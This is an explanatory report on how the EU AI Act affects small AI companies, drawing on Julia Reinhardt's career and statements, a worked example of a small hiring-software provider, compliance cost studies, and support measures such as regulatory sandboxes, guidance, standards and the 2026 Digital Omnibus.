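# Julia Reinhardt on the EU AI Act and Small Companies

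## Who is Julia Reinhardt, and what have they said about the AI Act and small companies?

Julia Reinhardt is a former German diplomat and privacy specialist who spent about four years working on how startups and small businesses could put European AI rules into practice. Those rules became the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It covers companies in the European Union and companies elsewhere that sell AI systems there, so it concerned startups in both California and Germany, and Reinhardt worked on it in both places. Since April 2024 they have headed public policy in Germany for NVIDIA, the American company whose chips train and run much of the world's AI.

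A company's duties under the Act depend mainly on what its AI system is for. The Act bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. A company may sell a high-risk system only after meeting a long set of requirements. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applicants, marking exams or judging whether someone can get a loan. A third group of systems carries only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or watching a synthetic video. Most other AI software, such as spam filters, faces almost no obligations. General-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, have their own rules.

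It can be hard to tell which AI systems count as high-risk. Nearly two years after the law entered into force, the European Commission was still collecting comments, due by 23 June 2026, on draft guidelines for classifying them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

Duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. For example, a ten-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system. It has heavier duties than a bakery chain that buys the software, which is a deployer. A company can also move from one role to the other, for example by putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system. Working this out takes some reading. CMS's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's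 question-and-answer guide for businesses, has an estimated reading time of 130 minutes.

Most startups are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the EU defines as companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Being an SME does not take a company out of the high-risk tier. The ten-person firm gets some relief but faces the same basic requirements as a multinational with a rival hiring product. Most of the worry about small companies stems from these shared requirements.

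The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, sent its proposal to the European Parliament on 21 April 2021. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *AI Regulation* that this was five years after the EU adopted its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Parliament and the member states each settled a position, and their negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The EU formally adopted the Act in spring 2024 (Smuha and Yeung, *The European Union's AI Act*). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Monsees and Fuß 2026, *The AI Act in Germany*), and its duties take effect in stages. RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, says in its public overview *AI Act* that the law is meant to encourage the spread of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

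### From the GDPR to NVIDIA

Reinhardt studied European affairs at Osnabrück and international relations at Sciences Po in Paris, and had a first career in the German diplomatic service, according to RegHorizon's *Julia Reinhardt*, a profile for an AI policy conference. Sources differ on how long that career lasted. Stiftung Mercator's *Julia Reinhardt*, a page from the German foundation that later gave Reinhardt a fellowship, lists it as 2002 to 2015. Rise of AI's *Julia Reinhardt*, a first-person biography for a Berlin conference, gives 15 years. Counted from 2002, 15 years would end in about 2017, which fits the RegHorizon profile's statement that Reinhardt had been consulting for four years by 2021.

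Reinhardt's postings included Rome, Berlin and San Francisco. Most relevant here, they took part in the early drafting of the GDPR and in the EU negotiations over it, and so saw from the government side how the EU makes a technology law that binds every company, from search engines to dental practices. On the West Coast they also built contacts with startups and investors and served as Germany's media spokesperson.

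After leaving the service, Reinhardt advised technology companies and non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area on European regulation. *Julia Reinhardt*, a German-language profile from the transatlantic relations association Atlantik-Brücke, mentions startups that Reinhardt helped to implement the GDPR. Few people in the debate over the AI Act had, like Reinhardt, negotiated an EU technology law and then helped small firms comply with it. None of the biographies links this work with small firms to Reinhardt's interest in implementation, though a connection seems plausible.

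By March 2021, Reinhardt was a Fellow in Residence at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser. There they assessed what European approaches to "trustworthy AI", the Commission's term for the kind of AI it wanted to encourage, could and could not offer in Silicon Valley. From August 2022 to July 2023 they were a Mercator Senior Fellow, working on a project called "AI-Governance – From Principles to Practice". They then continued at the European New School of Digital Studies, part of the Viadrina university in Frankfurt an der Oder. According to Atlantik-Brücke, they also worked on small companies at the AI Campus Berlin, a site that AI startups share. In their Rise of AI biography, Reinhardt gives the total time funded by Mozilla, Mercator and the New School as four years.

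Reinhardt joined NVIDIA four months after the political agreement on the AI Act and four months before the Act entered into force. All the fellowship work therefore dealt with a proposal or, at the latest, an agreed text that was not yet in force. Reinhardt was studying how small firms might carry out a law whose wording was still changing.

### Statements between 2021 and 2024

The earliest dated text is from March 2021, a month before the Commission's proposal. Mozilla Festival's *Will new European AI regulation have GDPR-like impact worldwide?* (2021) announced a session with Reinhardt and three other specialists, including Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. The GDPR had inspired privacy laws in other countries, and the session was to discuss whether the coming AI rules would have a similar influence, and whether they would make AI respect people's rights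 and remove bias. In a note to the organisers, Reinhardt hoped for an audience that would send "insights from all over the world". The announcement does not mention small companies, and it poses its main points as questions, so it is poor evidence of what answer Reinhardt expected.

Small companies came up six months later, on 15 September 2021, when Reinhardt sat on a panel at the *2nd AI Policy Conference* (2021), which RegHorizon held online with ETH Zurich. The panel's question was how SMEs and startups can prepare for AI technologies, innovate responsibly and take part in policy dialogue. The other speakers included Eva Kaili, then a member of the European Parliament, and Mislav Malenica, who ran the company Mindsmiths and headed the Croatian AI association. The programme shows that the organisers thought of Reinhardt as someone to ask about small companies, but it doesn't record Reinhardt's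 answers. The question was about preparing for AI in general, and the draft law, then five months old, was only one part of that.

Reinhardt's first stated aim appears in the description of her Mercator fellowship. By then, negotiations on the Act were well advanced. The member states settled their common position in December 2022, and Parliament voted on its own in June 2023. Stiftung Mercator describes Reinhardt as working between AI companies, the state, civil society and science, and as wanting to help turn the "necessary regulatory intentions" of European AI policy into practice, so that they do not end up as "paper tigers". The one-sentence project description, written in the third person, does not explain why the intentions might fail, and it mentions AI companies without singling out small ones.

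An older version of Rise of AI's *Julia Reinhardt* makes the link to small companies explicit. Its heading already gives Reinhardt's NVIDIA title, but the text describes them as "currently" at the New School and the AI Act as "upcoming", so they probably wrote it between the end of the Mercator fellowship and the spring of 2024. Reinhardt writes that during the Mozilla and Mercator years they examined what small AI companies across the world can do to prepare for and implement the emerging "guardrails". At the New School, Reinhardt worked on how startups and small businesses can implement European approaches to regulation "so they can actually have the societal impact that we hope for".

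### A concern that the rules should work

In both wordings, the danger is that the law will be too weak. A paper tiger looks fierce but does nothing, and companies could ignore a law like that or satisfy it by filling in a form. Businesses usually complain that regulation does too much. The organisers of the 2021 conference quoted one such complaint on their website, from David Campos Pavon of Nestlé, who argued that more complex regulation limits the opportunity to innovate. Reinhardt, as Mercator reports it, worries that the rules will achieve too little. The foundation also calls the regulatory intentions "necessary", and the "we" in "that we hope for" includes Reinhardt among the people who want the law to succeed.

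Small companies matter here as a means of making regulation work. The "they" in the biography's sentence could refer to the startups, but it more likely refers to the regulatory approaches, which are the subject. On that reading, the argument is that European rules on AI will have their intended effect on society only if the companies that must follow them can do so, and many of those companies are small. Reinhardt does not explain how the rules would fail. A small provider might never understand that the Act applies to it. It might understand, but produce documents that change nothing about the product. It might also give up and withdraw the product, but then the rule would be too burdensome, which is hard to reconcile with the image of a paper tiger. These problems need different remedies, but the biographies do not distinguish between them.

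Someone who wants workable rules for small firms may ask for clear guidance and affordable testing, which leave every duty in place. The same person may also want to remove a duty they consider too much for a firm of ten people. Reinhardt does neither in these texts, so anyone who cites them as support for deregulation, or for keeping every provision as it stands, is adding a claim that Reinhardt didn't make.

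Lighter rules don't always help small companies, either. During the negotiations, Germany, France and Italy opposed the tiered rules then planned for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, and proposed company pledges and codes of conduct instead. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported that networks such as Digital SME, which represents smaller technology firms, warned that this would shift responsibility for complying with the law onto companies further down the supply chain, which can include small ones. Reinhardt's view of this dispute would do much to clarify what they meant by rules that small businesses can implement, but the biographies don't mention it.

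Reinhardt also takes no recorded position in these biographies and programmes on most of the specific questions an SME would ask about the Act. These include questions about conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale; technical documentation, the file in which a provider shows how it built and tested the system; harmonised standards, the European technical standards that offer a simpler way to show compliance; and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under an authority's supervision. Whether small firms should have lighter duties than large ones does not come up either.

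Two subjects, SME representation and guidance, get slightly more coverage. The 2021 panel had policy dialogue in its title, so SME representation was at least open for discussion. In the older Rise of AI biography, Reinhardt describes a study of what small companies can do to prepare. That would presumably yield advice for the companies, but it doesn't address what guidance the authorities owe them. It would go too far to claim that Reinhardt has no position on standards or sandboxes, because four years of paid work on implementation and a consulting practice that covered the AI Act very likely produced talks and papers with firmer views than a speaker profile can fit.

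There is too little evidence here to show a change of mind, because no two of the dated statements address the same question in a comparable way. The subject shifts from the worldwide influence of European rules in March 2021 to their use by small companies from that September on. The two subjects are compatible, since an EU law that reaches Californian startups raises both questions. The shift also follows the Act's progress from an idea to a text that companies would have to obey. The closest thing to continuity is the hope for "societal impact", which appears in almost the same words in both versions of the Rise of AI biography.

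The later version dates from Reinhardt's time at NVIDIA. The sentence about small businesses is now in the past tense and describes work that Mozilla, Mercator and the New School had paid for. Reinhardt writes that in their current job they focus on how nations can navigate the "pros and cons" of AI in support of their economic, social and sustainability goals. This description includes no position on the AI Act. According to Atlantik-Brücke, the job is to keep in touch, from Berlin, with politicians in the federal and state governments, think tanks and industry associations. NVIDIA's entry in the German lobby register, the public list of organisations that try to influence federal politics, includes Reinhardt's name. NVIDIA sells to AI developers of every size and has a commercial interest in how Europe regulates them, which the foundations behind the earlier work did not have in the same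 way. Reinhardt's concern about paper tigers dates from the fellowship, and nothing in these profiles indicates that it is NVIDIA's position.

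## What does the Act demand of a small developer, and how heavy is the burden?

Reinhardt worked for four years on whether small companies can carry out the rules, which depends on what the rules require. A hypothetical company has 12 staff and one product, software that reads job applications, gives each candidate a score from 0 to 100 and shows the employer a ranked list. The company trained the software on past hiring decisions from a few customers.

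### From classification to the first sale

The company starts by classifying its product. Hiring software is in point 4 of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which makes it high-risk under Article 6 unless an exemption applies. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, so a tool that only puts CVs into a common format might be exempt. A system that profiles people is never exempt, and scoring candidates on their likely suitability is profiling, so the company can't use the exemption. Its duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope.

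Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The company must work out whom the software could harm, and how. The software might mark down parents who took a career break, or people with foreign degrees. An employer might misuse it by rejecting everyone under 50 points without reading their applications. The company has to reduce these risks, test the product against thresholds it set beforehand, and repeat the process when new evidence comes in.

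The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (Article 10). Hiring records from a few customers may fall well short of that. If those customers mostly hired men, the software may have learned to favour men, and the company has to look for this bias and correct it. Checking for ethnic bias is harder because it requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. The Act allows providers to use such data under strict conditions, but small firms are unsure how to do so safely. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance called this a "compliance dilemma" in an interview for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung.

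The company must write the technical documentation (Article 11) before the first sale, in enough detail for an authority to check it, and update it whenever the product changes. Keeping it up to date may be harder than writing it. Jungheinrich, a forklift maker with far more staff than our company, told Hacker and colleagues that it didn't yet know how to keep its 20 or 50 documents current. The company must also give instructions for use to employers who buy the software (Article 13).

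Two duties affect the product's design directly. The software must record events automatically (Article 12), so that someone can later find out, for example, which version of the model scored an applicant. It must also allow human oversight (Article 14). A recruiter must be able to understand a score, ignore it or override it, and the design should discourage recruiters from trusting the software out of habit. Article 15 adds requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

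Article 17 requires a quality management system, which concerns the company more than the product. The company must have written procedures for who approves a design change, how staff carry out tests and handle data, who deals with the authorities and what happens after an incident. Medical device makers have had similar systems for years. A company of twelve people probably has to build one from scratch, although the Act lets it scale the system to its size.

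The company must then put the product through a conformity assessment (Article 43). If the product passes, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers itself and the system in an EU database (Article 49). After the sale, it must collect evidence on how the software performs at its customers' offices (Article 72) and report serious incidents. A substantial change to the product requires a new assessment, which is awkward for a company that releases software every two weeks, so it helps to describe expected changes in the first assessment.

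Much of this is what a careful developer would do anyway. Empion, a real German company in the HR field, is about the closest match to the example among the firms that Hacker and colleagues interviewed. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and described documentation as part of good engineering. Zerhusen also told them that for smaller companies compliance is "virtually impossible due to limited resources". The two remarks are easier to reconcile than they look. Empion began early and had people to spare for it, and Zerhusen's complaint was about the time it takes to read and interpret the law. (Zerhusen put the Act at about a thousand pages. It fills 144 in the Official Journal.)

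### Who checks the product

The 12-person company assesses its own system. Under Article 43 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), so does the provider of a system for hiring, exams, credit scoring or any other use in Annex III except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces, may choose between self-assessment and a notified body, an outside assessor with state approval, if they have applied harmonised standards. If they have not, or if the standards don't exist yet, they must go to the notified body. A product that already needs an outside check under safety law, as many medical devices do, goes through that check with the AI requirements added.

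This removes one of the larger costs that people associate with the Act. For comparison, a healthcare startup with a system for predicting brain pressure said in the *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) that certification under the existing medical device rules would cost €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of around 12 months for a notified body. The CV-screening company avoids both the fee and the wait, but it has no certificate to show customers, who must rely on its own word that the system complies. If an authority later disagrees with the company's assessment, the company is responsible for the mistake.

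Harmonised standards are meant to make self-assessment less uncertain. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data, but an engineer can't test for that without knowing what counts as sufficient. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn such phrases into technical specifications. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and published its reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity (Article 40). Authorities then assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

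Following a standard is voluntary. A company can prove compliance in another way, such as with an expert legal opinion, but that is expensive, and Hacker and colleagues worry that authorities will come to distrust companies that do it. Small firms therefore benefit more from standards than large firms do, and delays hurt them more. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a second one at the end of August 2025. EU lawmakers wrote in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, that late standards and late national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". This is better evidence than a complaint from industry because it comes from the institutions that passed the Act.

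In 2025 Kilian, Jäck and Ebel asked 23 European AI providers about the draft standards. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that CEN and CENELEC were planning about 35 standards and that putting one into practice takes 6 to 12 months. Hacker and colleagues, including Kilian, report "at least 12 months". Multiplying either figure by 35 would overstate the total, because a company can work on several standards at once and will not need all of them. The price of the documents matters less than the time. Hacker and colleagues put it at €100 to €300 each, so the whole set would cost between €3,500 and €10,500, and the EU's top court ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards behind product-safety law must be free to read.

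According to the interviews, large multinationals, many from outside Europe, dominate the committees that write the standards, and small companies rarely have anyone to send. A 12-person firm that gave one engineer to a committee for half the week would lose about 4% of its working time. The standards will therefore probably suit companies that have a compliance department.

### What compliance costs

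The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 study by Renda and colleagues for the Commission's impact assessment of its own proposal. They estimated that a company with 50 employees and one product would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* quotes this passage. The Commission paid for the study and wanted its law to pass, so it had little reason to inflate the number. But Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of complying with a draft, three years before the final text.

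The burden of a bill that size depends on how many people the company employs. Divided among 50 employees, the lower figure comes to €4,320 each. The same amount would come to €18,000 each at the 12-person company and €216 each at a company of 1,000. The burden is uneven because much of the work does not shrink with the company. Somebody has to read the law, write the procedures and document the model, however few customers the product has.

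Not all of the cost is fixed. If only half of the €216,000 is, and the rest falls in proportion to staff, the small company pays about €134,000, or €11,160 per employee, which is still more than two and a half times as much per head as the company of 50. The calculation is crude, and a company that already tests and documents its product has done part of the work, but the disadvantage would disappear only under very different assumptions.

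In appliedAI Institute for Europe's data, the median German AI startup had raised between €1.42 million and €2.42 million in total, depending on its risk class. The estimated first-year cost is between 9% and 22% of that.

The interviews on standards produced a higher figure in the long run. It was about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized companies as a starting point, or a million euros over five years. The summary on the OECD site doesn't break the sum down, and the sample consisted of "leading" providers, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, so it's hard to tell what the figure means for a firm of 12. The German AI Association, a trade body, and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm, published the study. They ask for fewer standards, later deadlines and subsidies, which would save their members and portfolio companies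 money.

Liebl and Klein asked startups what compliance would cost, and half of the 63 that answered gave sums between €160,000 and €330,000, close to the estimate from the impact assessment. These answers add less evidence than they seem to, because some startups may have already known that estimate. One French startup replied: "Not estimable. We are 4 and do not have a quality referent."

### Expectations in 2022, and a later count

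Opponents of the Act could easily cite two numbers from that survey. In its summary, Liebl and Klein report that 50% of startups expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and that 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. They surveyed 113 startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden between mid-October and mid-November 2022, along with 15 venture capital firms.

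The second number is unreliable. In the body of the same survey, around 12% are considering leaving or stopping, while 16% is the share expecting the Act to *help* their business. The question allowed several answers and drew 142 of them, so the percentages may be shares of answers rather than of companies. Either way, fewer than 20 startups are considering leaving or stopping, and that doesn't mean they will.

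The first number is more reliable, but it is still only an expectation. The negotiators had not finished the law, and 35% of the respondents had not looked into it before the survey. The respondents came from the networks of the organisers, who included appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, and several national AI associations. The organisers recommended a narrower high-risk category in the same document. The respondents also expected technical documentation to be manageable, whereas the companies that spoke to Hacker and colleagues three years later named it among the heaviest burdens. The survey is a useful record of the mood among startups before the Act was adopted, but it can't show how the Act affected them.

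It also asked startups to classify their own flagship product, and about a third chose high-risk. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In 2026 appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit from the same group, studied the question again with a better method. Its team collected the uses that 628 German AI startups describe on their websites, had five language models classify each use, and then had people review the results. The team could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, and 48.3% were low-risk.

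So three startups in four do not face the list of duties that the CV-screening company does. The institute's conclusion that the Commission's range "does not apply to German AI startups" goes further than the data allow. The Commission counted applications, while the institute counted companies, classifying each by its riskiest product, and the average company in the sample had about four products. If 7% of all products were high-risk and scattered at random, about a quarter of companies with four products would have at least one high-risk product. But high-risk products cluster, since a health startup tends to make several health products, so the share of applications that are high-risk is probably between 7% and 25%, which overlaps with the Commission's range.

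The reviewers also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), which makes the count too high. They moved 55 of the 197 startups that the language models had labelled high-risk to a lower class, so the count depends heavily on their judgement. The institute assumed that the Digital Omnibus would change only dates, but the adopted law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which could take some industrial systems out of the high-risk class. Bavaria's digital ministry paid for the study as part of a programme that helps companies comply with the Act, and a high count strengthens the case for such programmes.

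High-risk startups had raised more on average (€7.16 million) than low-risk ones (€5.66 million), with no obvious sign that investors had turned away from the high-risk group. The figures are weak evidence of the Act's effect, though, because they date from July 2024, a month before it entered into force.

### Other obstacles

Uuk and Tamkivi (2025), in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, accept that European startups have a hard time but blame national bureaucracy rather than the Act. Founding a company in Estonia takes ten minutes online and costs about €200. In Belgium it costs more than €1,000 in notary fees and can take weeks, and in Greece or Italy it can take months. Hiring, raising money and selling across borders require further paperwork in each country.

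This is plausible, and a startup meets these obstacles whatever its product does. But the AI rules that Uuk and Tamkivi defend apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which about ten companies in the world build. They argue, reasonably, that Meta and Google can afford safety tests. They do not discuss what Article 17 costs a company with 12 employees. Their position also suits the organizations they work for. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong rules on powerful AI, and Tamkivi is a partner at Plural, a venture fund that would profit if its startups could expand across Europe more easily.

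Hacker and colleagues write that the Act "is not the main obstacle" and that companies struggle most with overlapping EU laws. They base this on 15 interviews and a workshop in September and October 2025. The bank N26 told them that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with what German banking supervisors already require. At Tiplu, a medical software company, the head of compliance considered human oversight the only really new element. A study for the European Parliament's industry committee also warned of overlapping duties, as CADE reported in *EU AI Act faces complexity test*.

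The German AI Association also supported this work, contributed to the 2022 survey and co-published the interviews on standards. Its members gain if lawmakers merge or remove duplicate duties. Three of the main sources on the burden are therefore linked to the same trade body, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected studies would be. However, a lobby would be unlikely to seek the finding that the Act is not the main problem.

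It is also less reassuring for some companies than for others. Banks and medical device makers face overlapping requirements because they already had rules on risk management and quality, and the fix for them is to recognise the work they have already done. The CV-screening company has to comply with the GDPR and employment law, but no earlier law required it to set up a quality management system or a technical file, so most of the Act's requirements are new to it.

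## Which measures are meant to help small companies, and do they work?

EU lawmakers expected small companies to struggle with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute counts 38 mentions of SMEs in the law, compared with seven of "industry". Lawmakers included four main kinds of help: supervised testing, guidance, a say in writing standards, and lighter versions of some duties. Reinhardt is not on record as favouring any of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted form of the Digital Omnibus, changed several of these measures in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties.

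### Regulatory sandboxes

A national authority runs a sandbox, alone or with authorities from other member states. A company applies, agrees on a plan with the authority, and then has a limited time to develop or test its system. The CV-screening company might run its software on one employer's applicants and check whether the scores differ between men and women, while officials comment on its risk management. At the end, the company gets a report on what it did and learned.

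The Commission's 2021 proposal allowed member states to set up sandboxes. Article 57 of the 2024 Act requires each state to have at least one, and Article 58 makes participation free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs. Article 62 gives priority access to SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU. A Californian startup without either may still apply, but gets no priority.

A participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act. If another authority, such as the data protection regulator, helped supervise the project and gave guidance, the participant can't be fined under the law that authority enforces either. The company still has to pay for any harm it causes to other people. If the officials find a serious risk that nobody can reduce, they can stop the test, and they have to tell the AI Office, the Commission's department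 for AI.

Sandboxes in other fields often relax the rules temporarily. In December 2026 the member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in general, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Sandboxes under the AI Act offer much less relief. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, concludes that the Act probably still applies inside them, as do the GDPR and consumer law. An exception allows the reuse of personal data, but only for certain projects in the public interest, and hiring software is unlikely to qualify.

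Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that many companies will want to take part on these terms. A participant may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors. The Act binds those officials to confidentiality, and Spain's rules provide for keeping the information secret permanently, but a company also reveals its weaknesses to the people who may later enforce the law against it. Taking part also doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard would. Authorities and notified bodies only have to take the exit report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent.

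The German AI Association, the trade body that supported much of the research on costs, asked in March 2026 for sandbox participants to receive such a presumption. This would help the CV-screening company more than a faster assessment would, because the company assesses its own product and does not have to wait for a notified body. It would also spare companies from proving the same thing twice. The main objection is that the presumption could make a product look safer than it is. Differences between national sandboxes increase this risk. Ahern expects companies to seek out the most lenient one, and a presumption issued there would hold in all 27 member states. It seems reasonable to grant a presumption only once the sandboxes follow common rules, and only for the requirements the authority tested.

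Those common rules are late. The Commission must set them in an implementing act, which was still a draft on 6 March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on it (EDPS, 2026). In July the Omnibus added governance to the subjects that the implementing act must cover. Member states have had to design their sandboxes in the meantime.

Most EU countries had made little progress on their sandboxes. Ahern sorted them by their public plans in mid-2025 and found one running sandbox, in Spain. Five countries were building one, four had declared an intention and 16 had published no detailed plans. Greece is missing from the count. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, repeated the count of one in April, and The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) gave the same number in May. However, the Future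 of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had already called Denmark's sandbox operational. The disagreement is probably about definitions, since Denmark's data protection authority has run a sandbox for AI projects that raise questions under the GDPR. The official count of one is based on information from 2025, and the true number may now be higher. Finland, for example, expected to have its sandbox rules in force by February 2026. The Omnibus postponed the original deadline of 2 August 2026 by a year.

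Spain's pilot sandbox accepted 12 of the 44 applications it received between late December 2024 and 30 January 2025. One of the 12 was an HR tool that checks candidates' applications against job requirements, so the sandbox would have suited the example company. In December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines to help other companies comply. But 12 places is very few. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found 142 high-risk startups in its German sample alone, and a German sandbox of the same size would need 12 rounds to take them all.

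Supporters often cite the sandbox of Britain's financial regulator. The Future of Life Institute writes that companies which completed testing there received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that authorisation took 40% less time. The investment figure doesn't show that the sandbox caused the extra investment, because the regulator had picked promising companies. Faster authorisation has no close equivalent for the CV-screening company, which needs no authorisation. Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work.

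The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs. It covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Few small companies build either kind of system. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must use a national sandbox or, under Article 60, test the tool with willing employers outside a sandbox.

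### Guidance and simpler forms

Advice can reach far more companies than a sandbox can. Under the 2021 proposal, member states were to run awareness campaigns for small providers and, "where appropriate", open a channel for their questions. Article 62 of the 2024 Act goes further. It requires member states to offer training and answer queries, and the AI Office to supply templates and a single information platform. Article 11 also lets small companies submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

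Some of these measures already exist. Companies can send questions to the European Commission's service desk, and Austria runs its own. The Commission's *Article 58*, a page on its service desk's site, shows the text of the law next to a plain summary, with a warning that the summaries are not legally binding.

The documents that would save the most work have been slower to arrive. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026 but were still a draft in June. When lawmakers amended Article 11 in July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, they still wrote that the Commission "shall establish" the simplified form, and they set no date for it. They did set a date of 2 September 2027 for a template on monitoring products after sale.

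The form may also simplify less than its name suggests. A small company still has to supply every element on the Act's list for technical documentation, including the system's design, training data and test results, so it still has to do the testing. A good form could make clear how much detail an authority expects, which would greatly help a firm without a lawyer.

A more general complaint is that advice doesn't protect the company that follows it. If the service desk tells a startup that its product is low-risk, a national authority may later disagree, and the startup faces the consequences. Inside a sandbox, following official guidance does protect a company against fines. But binding answers would require officials to examine each product properly, which would make the service desk as slow and selective as a sandbox. A quick answer that is usually right is probably more useful than a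 slow binding one to a company that wants to know whether the Act applies to it.

The EU may also offer too many kinds of support. Besides sandboxes and service desks, it supports more than 150 regional digital innovation hubs and four large testing facilities, for farming, health, manufacturing and cities. The testing facilities alone are due to receive more than €220 million over five years. Ahern complains that a company can spend a lot of time working out which of these to use, and wants the EU to review them all and publish a clear guide, which would cost little.

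### A say in the standards

The 2021 proposal gave standards a central role but did not ask member states to help small companies take part in writing them. Article 62 of the 2024 Act does ask them to. Small companies also have a place in the advisory forum, which advises the Commission and the member states on the Act.

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. To take part, a company first joins a mirror committee at its national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, which can then nominate the company's engineer as an expert in a European working group. The national bodies vote on the finished drafts. A multinational with offices in ten countries can join ten mirror committees, while the 12-person company can join one, if it can spare the engineer for the meetings, travel and reading. Some national bodies also charge a fee.

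Small firms can pool their efforts instead. Small Business Standards, an association that the EU helps to fund and whose members include the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, sends experts to European committees on behalf of SMEs. These experts can comment on drafts but can't vote. The arrangement makes sense, because having one person read every draft for thousands of companies is a far better use of time than having each company read a few pages. But an expert in hiring software would object to different sentences than an expert in medical imaging, and a small association can't send both to every meeting.

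Article 62 requires member states to "facilitate" small companies' participation in developing standards, but it doesn't specify how many should take part or who should pay them. A government could comply just by publishing a web page. AI providers interviewed in 2025 still described committees dominated by large multinationals. The Omnibus left Article 62 unchanged and called for more standards, meant to help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. These should lower costs for SMEs in the long run, but small companies that want a say in them will have to send people to more meetings.

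### Lighter duties

The remaining measures reduce what a small company must pay or do. The 2021 proposal required assessors to charge small providers less for a conformity assessment, and Article 62 of the Act keeps this discount. It could help a small maker of biometric software that needs a notified body, but not the CV-screening company, which pays no fee.

The final Act limits fines for small companies more firmly than the proposal, which only asked authorities to consider a small provider's interests and economic viability. Under Article 99, a large company that breaks the provider duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If the CV-screening company has a turnover of €1 million, it can be fined at most €30,000.

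That is less than a quarter of the €134,000 that compliance might cost it in the first year on the rough calculation above, so a cynical founder could decide to risk the fine. This would be unwise for most, because an authority can also order a product off the market, and this company has only one. But with the cap, the threat of a fine gives small companies little reason to comply, so the system depends on authorities being willing to use their other powers.

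The Omnibus made its most useful change for small firms in quality management. The 2024 Act let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, comply with parts of the quality management system in a simplified way (Article 63). The example company, with 12 employees, was slightly too large to qualify. The European Parliament and Council extended this relief to all SMEs that have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A company usually counts as a partner if it owns 25% or more of another. The EU's definition makes exceptions for venture capital funds, so an ordinary startup can normally still use the relief, but one that has sold a 30% stake to an industrial group can't. The Commission must first publish guidelines on which parts a company may simplify, and again the law gives no date.

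The Omnibus also created a category above SMEs, the small mid-cap, which covers companies with up to about 750 staff. These companies now get the simplified documentation and the lower cap on most fines. The aim is to stop a growing company from losing all its relief when it hires its 250th employee.

None of these measures removes a requirement for high-risk systems. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, has argued for tiering duties by company size, so that small providers would have fewer. The higher cost per employee in small firms is a good argument for this. The EU has already done it in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, which exempts small platforms from many duties and keeps the heaviest for those with at least 45 million users in the EU.

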